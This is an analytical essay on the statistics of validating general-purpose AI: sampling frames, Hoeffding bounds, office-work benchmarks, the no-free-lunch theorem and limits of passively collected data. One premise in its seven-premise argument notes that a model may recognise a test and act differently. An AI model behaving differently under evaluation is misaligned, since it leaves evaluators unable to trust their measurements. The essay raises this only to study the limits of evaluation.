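# Why general AI is hard to validate by sampling tasks or by trial and error

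## What a test on a sample can establish

Validating a machine learning system means finding out whether it does its job well enough on cases it has not seen before. Developers usually collect a sample of cases with known answers, run the system on them, and use the share it gets right to estimate how well it will do in use. This method has a solid mathematical basis for systems with one fixed job. Developers test large language models in much the same way, but these programs, which are trained on huge quantities of text, can attempt almost any task that a person can put into words. Researchers disagree about whether the method can support the same kind of conclusion for these models, and part of the disagreement is about what a sample can show even in the best case.

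### Training sets, test sets and populations

Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the basic method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. The split is needed because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* explains, a model can get a perfect score on its training examples by memorising each one with its answer, and such a model may do no better than guess on anything new. A test therefore needs unseen items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model that has already taken in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to a student who received the exam paper in advance.

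Suppose a hospital wants a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, for the narrow task of marking each chest scan as urgent or not urgent. The target population is all the cases about which the test result should support a claim, here every chest scan the hospital's own department will take over, say, the next year. The evaluators can't draw from next year's scans, so they use last year's archive as their sampling frame, the list or source from which they draw test items. Statistics Canada's *Sampling* says a frame should be complete and up to date, and gives the example of a telephone list, which leaves out households without a telephone. An archive that lacks the scans from the emergency ward's portable machine has the same defect.

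In the strict sense, a representative sample is one that the evaluator draws from the target population with known probabilities, so that she can bound the error. People often use the phrase more loosely, for a sample that looks like the population. According to Statistics Canada's *Sample design*, the strict sense requires selecting units at random, giving every unit a known and positive chance of selection, and using those chances to calculate both the estimate and its error. The chances need not be equal, so the hospital may draw rare conditions more often than common ones and correct for this by weighting. If it picks scans by convenience, it can generalise from them only by making what the agency calls the "often false assumption" that the sample is representative.

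Now a general case: an employer wants an AI assistant that will do any office work. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) names three origins for test tasks. Evaluators can watch the system in real operation, draw a sample from a distribution that represents real use, or design tasks themselves. For office work each has been tried in some form, and each gives a different list:

- *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) started from 11,536 work tasks arranged by occupation and analysed workers' ratings of AI output on 6,648 of them. The workers chose which task to rate from the list for their own occupation.
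- METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, designed 228 tasks, broadly from software engineering. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the tasks such a method needs as "thought to be sampled from some relevant task distribution".
- An employer could also keep a log of what its staff ask the assistant to do. But the conversations that reach a human grader often get there through a complaint or a flag, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is usually not a probability sample.

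Last year's archive and next year's scans differ in minor ways. It is much less clear how any of these lists relates to "any office work".

### The guarantee

Suppose the hospital has done everything right and has drawn *n* scans, independently and at random, from its target population. Write *p* for the true success rate, the share of all scans in the population that the classifier would get right, and *p̂* for the share it gets right in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, then gives

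P( |*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *e* ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*ne*²)

The chance that the measured and the true success rate differ by *e* or more is at most 2 exp(−2*ne*²). Lecture slides from RPI (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute) apply this two-sided form to the worry that a model with a good test score got lucky. For a test of 1,000 scans, the bound works out as follows.

| Margin *e* | Upper limit on the chance of a larger error, *n* = 1,000 |
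|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | above 100%, so no information |
| 3 points | 33% |
| 4.3 points | 5% |
| 5 points | 1.3% |
| 10 points | about 4 in a billion |

Most people want the row at 5%. Setting 2 exp(−2,000*e*²) equal to 0.05 gives *e* = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. If the classifier gets 930 of the 1,000 scans right, the hospital can state with 95% confidence that the true success rate is between roughly 88.7% and 97.3%.

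The margin shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many scans. A margin of one point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 scans. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000, from the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds error in only one direction. The same textbook gets 10,000 from the normal approximation, which, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, is not strictly guaranteed to hold at finite sample sizes.

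The formula includes neither the size of the population nor anything about the classifier. Statistics Canada notes that in surveys, once a population is large enough, doubling it barely changes the sample size needed. The number of possible office tasks is therefore not an obstacle in itself. A thousand independent random draws from a trillion tasks would be as informative as a thousand from a million, if such draws were possible. The bound also holds for any classifier, whether a simple rule or a neural network that nobody understands. Nickel (2024) argues in *Epistemic limits of passive data collection in complex social systems* that the train-test method owes its success to this property, which means evaluators who control the data collection need no further assumptions about the world. He also insists that the method infers a model's error on new cases and does not measure it, and the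 inference is reliable only if its conditions hold.

### The conditions that do the work

There are four of them: independence, a single population, correct scoring, and a test set that nobody has used for tuning.

Test items can easily fail to be independent. If the 1,000 scans come from 100 patients with ten scans each, and the classifier tends to get a patient's scans all right or all wrong, then the test has closer to 100 independent items, for which the margin is 13.6 points. Repeating an item is also no substitute for adding a new one. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so repetition improves precision somewhat, but it measures only how consistent the model is on that question, not how it would do on questions left out of the test. When two models classify the same scans, their scores are not independent of each other, so the margin for the difference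 between them needs its own calculation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares this to testing the same patients before and after a treatment.

The items must also come from the population the hospital wants to make a claim about. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70% of next year's scans will come from an old machine, on which the classifier is right 96% of the time, and 30% from a new machine, on which it is right 80% of the time. The true success rate is then 91.2%. But a test on 100,000 scans archived before the new machine arrived will give a score near 96%, with a margin of error under half a percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but only for scans from the old machine. This kind of difference between the mix of situations in the test and the mix in use is usually called distribution shift.

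Readers often can't tell which population of questions a general system's benchmark score refers to. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on the fixed questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", the success rate across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions even when there is too little evidence to conclude that they differ across the wider population. Even that population includes only questions similar to those in the benchmark, which may have little to do with what an office needs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed how benchmark builders choose their items and found that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, while only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws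 separately from subgroups. To show what can go wrong, it describes the reuse of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the items don't represent arithmetic in general.

For the hospital, correct scoring means that the reference labels are right. If the radiologists mislabel 3% of the scans, the measured rate can be off by up to three points on top of the sampling margin, and testing more scans won't remove that error. An office assistant is harder to score, because a report or a slide deck has no single right answer, and evaluators often leave the marking to another AI model. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, checks its automatic judges against human readers on 240 outputs drawn from a fixed list of 1,440 scored outputs, sixty for each type of work, spread across difficulty levels and score bands.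 This is proper sampling from a proper frame, which was possible because the outputs already existed and could be listed. The check helps establish whether the marks are right, but not whether the tasks represent office work.

The last condition is that the developers have not used the test set to make choices. According to a post on a Google policy blog about machine learning competitions, once a team changes its model in response to a test score, the model depends on the test data, and its score can keep rising while its true performance stays the same. Testing many models on the same data causes a milder problem even without such feedback. If a developer fixes twenty models in advance and tests them all on the same 1,000 scans, the margin of error at 95% confidence grows from 4.3 points for a single model to 5.8 points for all twenty together. That correction fails if the developer designs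 the twentieth model after seeing how the other nineteen did. Dive into Deep Learning acknowledges that the damage in practice may be smaller than the theoretical worst case, and evaluators can limit it by keeping the test items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began such a programme in July 2026, with datasets that model developers cannot see.

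### Building a system, showing that it works, showing that it is safe

Debates about general AI often conflate the claims that engineers cannot build such a system, that nobody can show it works, and that nobody can show it is safe.

The statistics above bear on whether general AI can be shown to be reliable, not on whether engineers can build it. The classifier has its true success rate whether or not anyone draws a sample, and an assistant might be reliable at every office task without anyone being in a position to know. Someone who doubts that general AI can be validated can therefore still believe that it is possible, or even that it is near, and a system that impresses everyone who tries it is not a counterexample to the doubt. Validation matters even if the system is good because, as Nickel argues, a model's accurate predictions are of no use to people who do not know that they can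 rely on them. Although people often rely on unvalidated things and get away with it, a hospital that has to decide today whether to act on a scan needs some reason to trust the output, and it does not yet know whether the output is correct.

A system works if its success rate over the target population is high enough. Whether it is safe depends on how often it fails harmfully, how bad those failures are, and whom they affect. A system can have either property without the other. An assistant that completes 97 office tasks out of 100, but sends the payroll file to a client in one of the other three, works by most standards and is not safe. An assistant that refuses every request is harmless but useless. A success rate gives every error the same weight and little information about rare ones. Even if the classifier gets all 1,000 scans right, the two-sided bound guarantees only a true success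 rate above about 95.7%. Sharper methods give a higher bound for perfect scores, but none can rule out failures altogether.

Official practice already partly reflects this difference. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the US institute's ARIA programme uses model testing to check whether a system performs as advertised, and adds red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and field testing with human users in realistic settings. Researchers at Princeton University applied twelve reliability metrics to 14 leading models over more than 500 benchmark runs and told NIST that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient", though they call their findings preliminary. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) also separates evaluations of performance from evaluations of impact,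 such as discrimination or physical harm.

### The argument in seven premises

The argument against validating general AI by sampling tasks or by trial and error is about whether these methods can demonstrate its performance and safety.

1. **Validation needs a representative sample.** A test result supports a claim about a system's use only if evaluators drew the test items from the situations in which people will use it, or have some other reason to think that the items stand for those situations.
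2. **Open-ended ability has no agreed population.** For a system with one task, evaluators can define the range of inputs and test within it. Wang and colleagues argue that this clear scope falls away when developers train a system for no specific task.
3. **The available data do not represent one.** Most large datasets come from passive data collection: developers take whatever a social process, such as publishing on the internet, happens to produce. Nickel offers a proof that under certain assumptions such data cannot validate a model for most of the domain.
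4. **A small test may not stand for the rest.** Evaluators might hope that success on a few hundred well-chosen tasks indicates a general ability, which would then carry over to tasks they did not try. That hope needs evidence of its own.
5. **Rare failures need too many trials.** If a serious failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 items will most likely contain no instance of it, and safety engineers working to far stricter limits face far longer tests.
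6. **Behaviour in a test may not carry over to use.** The tools, the users and the stakes can all change after release, and a model may recognise a test as a test and act differently.
7. **Real-world trials can cost too much.** With most technologies people learn by trial and error: they use the thing, observe its failures and correct them. This presupposes that they notice the failures and can afford them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* gives the difficulty, danger or unethical character of real-world tests as one reason why evaluators design artificial tasks.

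The conclusion is that neither a test on a sample nor experience in use can give people the assurance about a general system that the hospital can get about its classifier. Part of this conclusion can hold even if some of the premises are false. An employer who can list the tasks of its own office can answer premise 2 but still has to deal with rare failures. Someone who thinks early failures will be visible and easy to repair can accept the first six premises and still reject the conclusion about trial and error.

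## Whether general intelligence has a population of tasks to sample from

The hospital can define its target population as every chest scan its department will take over the next year. An employer who wants an assistant for any office work has no such definition, and according to premise 2, nobody has an agreed one for a system that is supposed to handle anything. Whether that is a serious problem depends partly on what people mean by general ability. If they mean a long list of skills, evaluators could in principle write out the list and sample from it, but if they mean the ability to learn skills that nobody has listed, it is less clear what evaluators would sample from.

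### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Both ideas go back to pioneers of AI. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, finds the first in Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. John McCarthy's aim was closer to making machines do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, takes a view closer to McCarthy's. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how well a system turns a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

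Chollet's main reason is that developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can reach any level of performance at a chosen task. The score is then weak evidence of how the system would do at anything else. When a person plays chess well, we can fairly infer some general ability, because the player had to learn chess with the same mind that learns everything else. We can't infer the same of a chess program, because much of the intelligence behind its play belongs to the researchers who wrote it. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

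He grants that a task score is the right measure when the only aim is to do the task as specified. The hospital's classifier is such a case, and *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) gives reading radiographic images as an example of a job for which benchmarks are appropriate. A task score is inadequate for a system that must handle situations its creators did not plan for, and handling them is much of the reason to want a general assistant.

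Chollet's definition still leaves the sampling problem. To measure how efficiently a system learns, an evaluator needs tasks for it to learn, and the definition includes a scope, the range of tasks over which the claim holds. The tasks used must also be ones the developer has not prepared for. A published list of such tasks doesn't stay valid for long, since developers can train on it.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) approaches the question through existing benchmarks. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and ends up outdoors. The paper compares this museum to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that one of its creators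 called an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and to GLUE, a set of language tests that its makers offered as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding.

Raji and colleagues argue that if such benchmarks measured a general ability, their builders would have chosen the tasks systematically, or from some theory of the ability. To them, the tasks look more like "samples of convenience", put together from whatever the team could easily get. They contrast these benchmarks with the speech recognition and translation contests that began in the 1980s, where people only had to check whether the test resembled the practical job.

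This is a good criticism of how people built those benchmarks, but the paper's other objection, that they are finite and specific, is weaker. Every sample is finite, and a museum with a thousand objects drawn at random from the whole world would be a decent guide to the world. Grover's museum is a bad guide because curators picked the rooms. To test general ability with a random sample, we would need a list of every possible task, or at least a procedure that could reach any of them, and nobody has one.

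### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

People who argue against general intelligence often cite the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a program sees four scans, learns the right answer for three of them, and must predict whether the fourth is urgent. If nothing is known about how scans relate to answers, the three known answers are equally consistent with the fourth scan being urgent or not urgent. Any prediction method is right in one case and wrong in the other, so it averages 50%. David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states it, every learning method gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible two-way classification problems.

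That average gives every conceivable problem the same weight, and almost all conceivable problems are noise. The same paper quotes the standard bound that a random string of *n* bits has at most a 2^(1−*k*) chance of having a description at least *k* bits shorter than itself. If the string is an answer key, at most about one random key in 524,000 has enough pattern to save even 20 bits. Real scans do have patterns, because scans that look alike mostly should get the same diagnosis. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) observes, learning would be impossible if all distributions were equally likely. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert's later discussion, gives the result in a more useful form, which is that how well a method does depends on how well it matches the weights that different problems actually have.

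The theorem rules out defining general ability as average performance over all possible tasks, weighted equally, because every learning method ties on that average. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks count for more. The theorem doesn't show that general AI is impossible or that tests fail. It is about learning from some cases to others without assumptions, whereas Hoeffding's inequality is about testing a finished system on random draws from a fixed population. The inequality holds even if that population has no pattern.

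### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

In the single-author preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources. On his account, the statement "this system is an AGI" is incomplete until the speaker names all four. The system must then satisfy nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires it to reach a set score with at least a set probability on a task drawn at random from the distribution.

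Suppose an assistant always succeeds at writing letters and always fails at reconciling accounts, and the standard for breadth is success on 90% of tasks.

| Office | Letters | Accounts | Success rate | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 3% | 97% | Yes |
| First, a month later | 96% | 4% | 96% | Yes |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 80% | No |

The same assistant is general in the first office but not in the second. The time budget can matter just as much. If the assistant could reconcile accounts given an hour per task instead of ten minutes, it would pass in both offices.

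Majumdar also claims in his abstract that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but his proof doesn't support this. It replaces a share of the tasks with one that the system fails, and the theorem requires that share to exceed the tolerated failure rate, which is 10% here. The assistant already fails 3% of the tasks in the first office, so the share of accounts would have to grow by more than seven percentage points before it stopped counting as general. A tiny change is enough only for a system exactly at the limit. The change must also shift weight onto tasks that the system fails, since more letters would only raise the score. A companion theorem on robustness has a similar flaw, because its last step holds only if the evaluator tolerates no failures.

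The point about needing a distribution of tasks still holds after these corrections, partly because it is so simple. Majumdar proves it by putting all the weight first on a task that the system can do and then on one that it can't. The point is still worth making because people constantly call systems general without saying over what distribution.

Majumdar separately infers from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can certify AGI and that a system cannot certify itself. Under that theorem, no program can read the code of any given program and always correctly determine a non-trivial fact about its behaviour. The hospital's evaluators, however, run one classifier on randomly drawn cases without reading its code, and they accept a 5% risk that their margin is wrong. Testing an office assistant this way would not require a procedure that works for every program and never errs, so the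 undecidability result has little bearing on whether sampling tasks can work.

### The argument from human conversation

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, give a more concrete reason to doubt that anyone could sample open-ended ability. They assume that an AGI must be able to hold a conversation. They argue that a trained model gives good results only on new data from the same distribution as its training data, and that conversation has no stable distribution. What a person says next depends on the setting, on both speakers' histories and intentions, and on everything said so far, so the distribution shifts even during a conversation. They consider human dialogue as varied as human culture as a whole, and conclude that there could never be enough data to train a machine on it.

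Landgrebe and Smith argue that existing recordings of conversation don't help. Interviews are stylised and cover a small fraction of the variety of conversation, and logs from assistants such as Siri and Alexa capture people talking to machines instead of to each other. They accept that a machine might learn to book haircuts, but they dismiss anything more ambitious, noting that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly in a question-answering test.

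GPT-2's successors also learned largely from text that nobody had collected as a representative sample of conversation, and they now converse on almost any subject. This counts heavily against the claim that nobody could build such a system. A defender could reply that Landgrebe and Smith meant conversation in its full generality, with its pauses, interruptions and hidden motives, and that no machine has mastered that. That may be true, but the lack of data has not confined useful systems to the narrow and stereotyped exchanges that Landgrebe and Smith expected.

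The success of language models is much weaker evidence against the claim that nobody can validate such a system. Even if a chatbot has satisfied everyone who has tried it, an evaluator who wants to put a margin of error on its success rate over human conversation must draw conversations with known probabilities from all those that people will have with it, including next year's. The variety that Landgrebe and Smith stress is not an obstacle, because Hoeffding's margin is the same for a varied population as for a uniform one. The changes they observe in the distribution are a bigger problem, because any list of conversations would be out of date by the time the evaluator drew from it.

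### Stipulating a population

The main reply to premise 2 is that evaluators can stipulate a population of tasks rather than discover one. An employer can define office work as a certain list of tasks, each weighted by the hours her staff spend on it. This gives her the task family and the distribution that Majumdar asks for. If the employer then draws tasks at random from this distribution, the guarantee from the hospital example also applies to her assistant.

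Wang and colleagues say that tests of single-task systems have an obvious target, a well-defined scope, and results that other evaluators can reproduce. Stipulating a population of tasks gives tests of a general system a target and a scope too. Their results are reproducible only if evaluators also fix the prompts, the tools and any further training, because, as Wang and colleagues stress, one model can behave very differently depending on how its users adapt it.

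This reply seems right, and it defeats any version of premise 2 that says a population is impossible even in principle. But it supports only a narrower claim. "Succeeds at 90% of the work on this list" is weaker than "can do office work", and two evaluators with different lists can report very different numbers without either being wrong. The usefulness of a stipulated population depends on how closely the list matches the work people want done, and on whether evaluators actually sampled from it at random.

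### Work that somebody pays for

Wages are one way to decide which tasks count. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, starts from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it takes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided at least 60% of the occupation's tasks are digital, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This selects 44 of the 831 occupations for which the team calculated wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and OpenAI released five per occupation, or 220 in all.

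Neither step is a random draw, because a cut-off determines the occupations and the experts decide what to write up, so nobody knows the probability that a given piece of work gets in. Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so wages determine which occupations are on the list but not how much each one counts in a plain average. The benchmark leaves out manual work and anything that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The prompt contains the full context, whereas in an office, finding out what the task is often takes effort. Performance fell when the team supplied less context.

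OpenAI published the first results in September 2025. Expert graders rated 47.6% of the work by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human professional's. The 220 tasks were not a random sample of work in the wider economy, so this figure has no known margin of error as an estimate of performance there. If they had been, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 9.2 points. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

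Benchmarks from 2026 move the borders of the list:

- *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations missing from GDPval. They are longer, with a median of 4.0 hours of expert work against 2.34, but the paper states that the new set is not a GDP-weighted sample.
- *JobBench* (2026) uses a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like to hand over to an AI agent. Its 130 tasks come from 35 occupations that combine high willingness with high economic exposure.
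- *DAYJOB* (2026) has tasks that end in documents such as credit memos and appeal letters, and much of its healthcare material concerns insurers, pharmacies and compliance.
- *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) turns to physical work, and combines wages with the time that people spend on everyday activities.

Each of these fills a gap, but they differ on what makes a task count. Cooking dinner for one's family earns no wage but takes a lot of time, so it has no weight on a list weighted by wages and plenty on one weighted by time. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) publishes labour times and estimated prices for all its tasks, so users can at least see and apply one possible set of weights.

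*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses paid freelance jobs instead. The freelance marketplace Upwork sorts work into 64 categories. The researchers dropped 21 of these, including work that needs physical labour, work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation, and work that graders could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They then advertised in the remaining 43 categories and bought samples of past work from the freelancers they hired. After removing unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

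Clients ordered most of these jobs, which is an advantage over tasks written for a test, but the jobs are not a random sample of freelance work. Freelancers chose what to offer, and presumably offered work that had gone well. Projects that require dealing with people were excluded, and 20 of the 43 eligible categories had no project. The researchers compared completion times with a random sample of Upwork jobs and found that they matched, with a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. That is good evidence that the projects are typical in length, but not much evidence that they are typical in other ways. At launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. *DAYJOB* still quotes this figure a year later, although it describes the agents of 2025.

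An employer who asked late in 2025 how much professional computer work AI could do might have heard 47.6%, from GDPval, or 2.5%, from a set of freelance projects. The two figures are compatible because they come from different tasks. The freelance projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and many involve design, audio or video. Differences in the agents and the grading may also explain some of the gap. Both teams set out to measure economically valuable work, but the employer couldn't have learned much about her own office from either figure.

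### Logs of real use

A developer could avoid arguments about weights by sampling tasks from the log of what people ask its system to do. Unlike the other two sources, the log gives the developer a complete list of recorded conversations. It can give each one a known chance of selection and so obtain a representative sample in the strict sense, at least of its own past traffic. Somebody still has to grade the answers, because the log doesn't record whether they were right.

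A company's usage log leaves out other companies' customers and work that people have not yet thought of giving to an AI system. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and usage patterns lagging indicators for this reason, and note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Logs are also difficult to use for validation because people choose what to ask partly by what today's systems can do.

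Suppose the earlier assistant, which writes letters but can't reconcile accounts, is used in an office where 30% of the work is accounts. The staff soon learn to do the accounts themselves, and after a month 97% of the tasks in the log are letters. A random sample from that log gives a success rate of about 97%, which is accurate for the work people bring to the assistant. If a manager assumes that rate applies to all the office's work and hands everything over, the success rate drops to 70%.

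The error can also go in the opposite direction, if staff give the assistant only problems they have already failed to solve. In either case, a better model changes what people ask for, so a log from before an upgrade is a poor guide to the requests that come after it. The hospital hardly has this problem, because the quality of its classifier has little effect on who needs a chest scan.

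## Why collecting more data does not make training and test sets representative

Suppose a film service wants to know how well its recommender would predict any user's rating of any film in the catalogue. Everyone agrees that the target population is every pair of a user and a film, weighted equally, and the service can list all the pairs. It also has plenty of data, because users leave ratings every day. But they rate films that they chose to watch, often from a handful that the recommender showed them, so the service does not know the chance that a given pair ends up in its data.

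This is passive data collection, and it is still the usual way to test recommenders. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls testing on a platform's past interactions the dominant paradigm. If researchers hold back part of the log at random, that part is a good sample of the whole log. Nickel's proof in *No Free Delivery Service* addresses whether it is also informative about the pairs missing from the log.

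### Many worlds that fit the same ratings

Nickel writes the truth as a function *f* that gives the correct answer for every pair. Nobody knows *f* in full. A possible world is any *f* that agrees with the observed ratings and with whatever the evaluator assumes about ratings in general. A setting is test-valid if, for at least one predictor, the estimated error *θ* is close to the true error *L* in nearly all possible worlds:

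P( |*θ* − *L*| ≤ *ε* ) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *ε* is the largest gap the evaluator tolerates, and *δ* is the largest chance they accept of the gap exceeding *ε*. The probability is over possible worlds with the data fixed, whereas in Hoeffding's inequality the world is fixed and the probability is over random draws of test items.

The main assumption is that the worlds have limited complexity. If we write all the ratings in a table, with a row per user and a column per film, the rank of the table is the smallest number of hidden factors that can reproduce it. In a table of rank 2, the two factors might be how funny and how violent each film is, and a user's ratings would depend only on how much she cares about humor and violence. These worlds are much more orderly than those of the no-free-lunch theorem.

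Even so, the data may not settle much. Take three users and three films:

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 3 | ? | ? |

If the rank is at most 2, Cara's row must be *x* times Ana's row plus *y* times Ben's. Her single rating gives one equation, 2*x* + 3*y* = 3, with two unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions. With *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 her row is (3, 4, 2), and with *x* = 1.5 and *y* = 0 it is (3, 1.5, 4.5). In both Ana's and Ben's rows, film A's rating is the average of the other two, and the same is true of any combination of their rows. Cara's row is therefore (3, *t*, 6 − *t*), where *t* can be any number. Her other two ratings could be 1 and 5, 5 and 1, or, if ratings aren't limited to a scale, −97 and 103.

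A recommender that predicts 3 for both films is exactly right in one of these worlds and off by 100 in another, even though both worlds fit every observed rating. If Cara gives film B a 4, film C must get a 2, and only one world fits all the ratings.

### How many users a test can cover

For a large table, Nickel states the condition using a sample graph, a network with users on one side, films on the other, and a line for each observed rating. To find its *k*-core, we delete every user and film with fewer than *k* lines, then delete any that have dropped below *k* as a result, and continue until nothing changes. In the example, Cara has only one line, so she is deleted at the first step, and the 2-core consists of Ana, Ben and the three films. A user with *k* ratings can still be deleted. For example, a user who has rated only two films, neither of which anyone else has rated, is not in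 the 2-core, because both films are deleted at the first step and she then has no lines left.

Nickel proves that if the world may have rank *k* and even one user or film lies outside the *k*-core, infinitely many worlds fit the data. If the evaluator also treats these worlds as equally likely, the probability that an estimate comes within any fixed distance of the true error is zero. Being in the core is necessary but not sufficient, so the data may still not determine the ratings of users inside it.

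In passively collected data most users and films are outside the core as soon as *k* is moderately large, because the number of ratings is heavy-tailed: a few users and films have very many and most have few. Popularity tends to feed on itself. In the Barabási–Albert model, a standard account of such growth, each newcomer to a network links to existing members with a probability proportional to the links they already have. This produces a power law, in which the share of members with more than *k* links falls roughly as *k*^(−*α*). Nickel assumes a power law of this kind, and his theorem then follows by counting. Among *n* users, the expected number *V* for whom testing can be valid satisfies

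E[*V*] ≤ *n* · *u*(*k*) · *k*^(−*α*)

where *u*(*k*) is a factor that changes only slowly. As an illustration he uses parameters that match Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings: 100,000 users, at least eight ratings each, and *α* = 2.38. The share of users with enough ratings is then (8/*k*)^2.38.

| Assumed rank of the world | Share of users for whom testing can be valid | Users out of 100,000 |
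|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 58.8% | 58,800 |
| 20 | 11.3% | 11,300 |
| 100 | 0.2% | about 245 |

These values come from a formula, not from counts of real readers, and they are upper limits because some users with enough ratings will still fall outside the core.

Nickel acknowledges that researchers dispute whether real data follow exact power laws. In the production data in *The Price of Isolation* (2026), the number of views per story looks like a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, while measures of deeper engagement curve downwards, more like a lognormal distribution. If the data were lognormal, the theorem's formula would change, but users with very many ratings would be even rarer, because the tail of a lognormal eventually falls faster than any power law.

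Nickel also looked for rival worlds in MovieLens 100k, a set of 100,000 film ratings long used as a standard benchmark for recommenders. He constructed 100 tables of approximately rank 50 that all reproduce the observed ratings almost exactly. On the missing ratings, the median gap between two tables was 23% to 49% of the rating range, or roughly 0.9 to 2 stars on a five-star scale, depending on the pair. For half of the missing ratings, the largest gap among all the tables exceeded 77% of the range, about three stars. His search rewarded each new table for being far from the earlier ones, so the experiment shows how much equally good worlds can differ rather than a typical difference.

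The problem also affects some groups more than others. If the world has rank 60, testing could be valid for 67% of the technicians in MovieLens but only 14% of the homemakers.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's result depends largely on letting ratings take any value. If 99,999 users' ratings are settled and one user's are not, an unlimited error on that user can make the average error arbitrarily large, so the whole test counts as invalid. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same user can shift the average error by at most 4/100,000 of a star. Likewise, if Cara's missing ratings must lie between 1 and 5 and all values are equally likely, a prediction of 3 is off by one star on average and never by more than two, which is a loose but usable bound. Nickel says only that his main results can "possibly be extended" to bounded answers. With real ratings, a few unsettled users hardly matter,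 but it would still matter if 88.7% of users were unsettled, as at rank 20 in the Book Crossing example.

The proof also depends only on which ratings are present, not on how the service got them. Read literally, it would rule out a test on 1,000 pairs that the service drew at random, because that test would leave nearly every user without a rating. But Hoeffding's inequality gives the same test a margin of about 0.17 stars for the average error, at 95% confidence. The two results are compatible because Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded errors and its probability is over the random draws of pairs. Nickel's theorem is best understood as applying to evaluators who have no random draws from the target population and must rely on assumptions about the world to make up for the missing ratings.

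This makes the remedy cheaper than he suggests. He calculates that in a domain of 10 million entities (users, say), with *α* = 2.5 and at least five observations for each, more than 9.9 million would have fewer than 100 observations. He concludes that a hand-built benchmark could never cover them all. Full coverage is necessary to settle the answers for every entity, as a service must do if it wants a guarantee for each user. But to estimate the average error, the service could pay a thousand randomly chosen users each to watch and rate a film chosen at random for them.

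Nickel argues against simply gathering more passive data by calculating that, for the same 10 million entities, it would take at least 2 × 10²¹ draws for a random entity to turn up once. The calculation mistakenly uses an entity's position in a numbered list where the power law calls for its number of observations. With the number of observations, the parameters imply about 83 million observations in total and at least five for every entity, so even the rarest should turn up about once in 17 million draws. Twenty times as much data would bring nearly every entity to about 100 observations. The real obstacle is probably that a growing service mostly gains new users and new films, which start with few ratings, and its existing users won't watch twenty times as many films.

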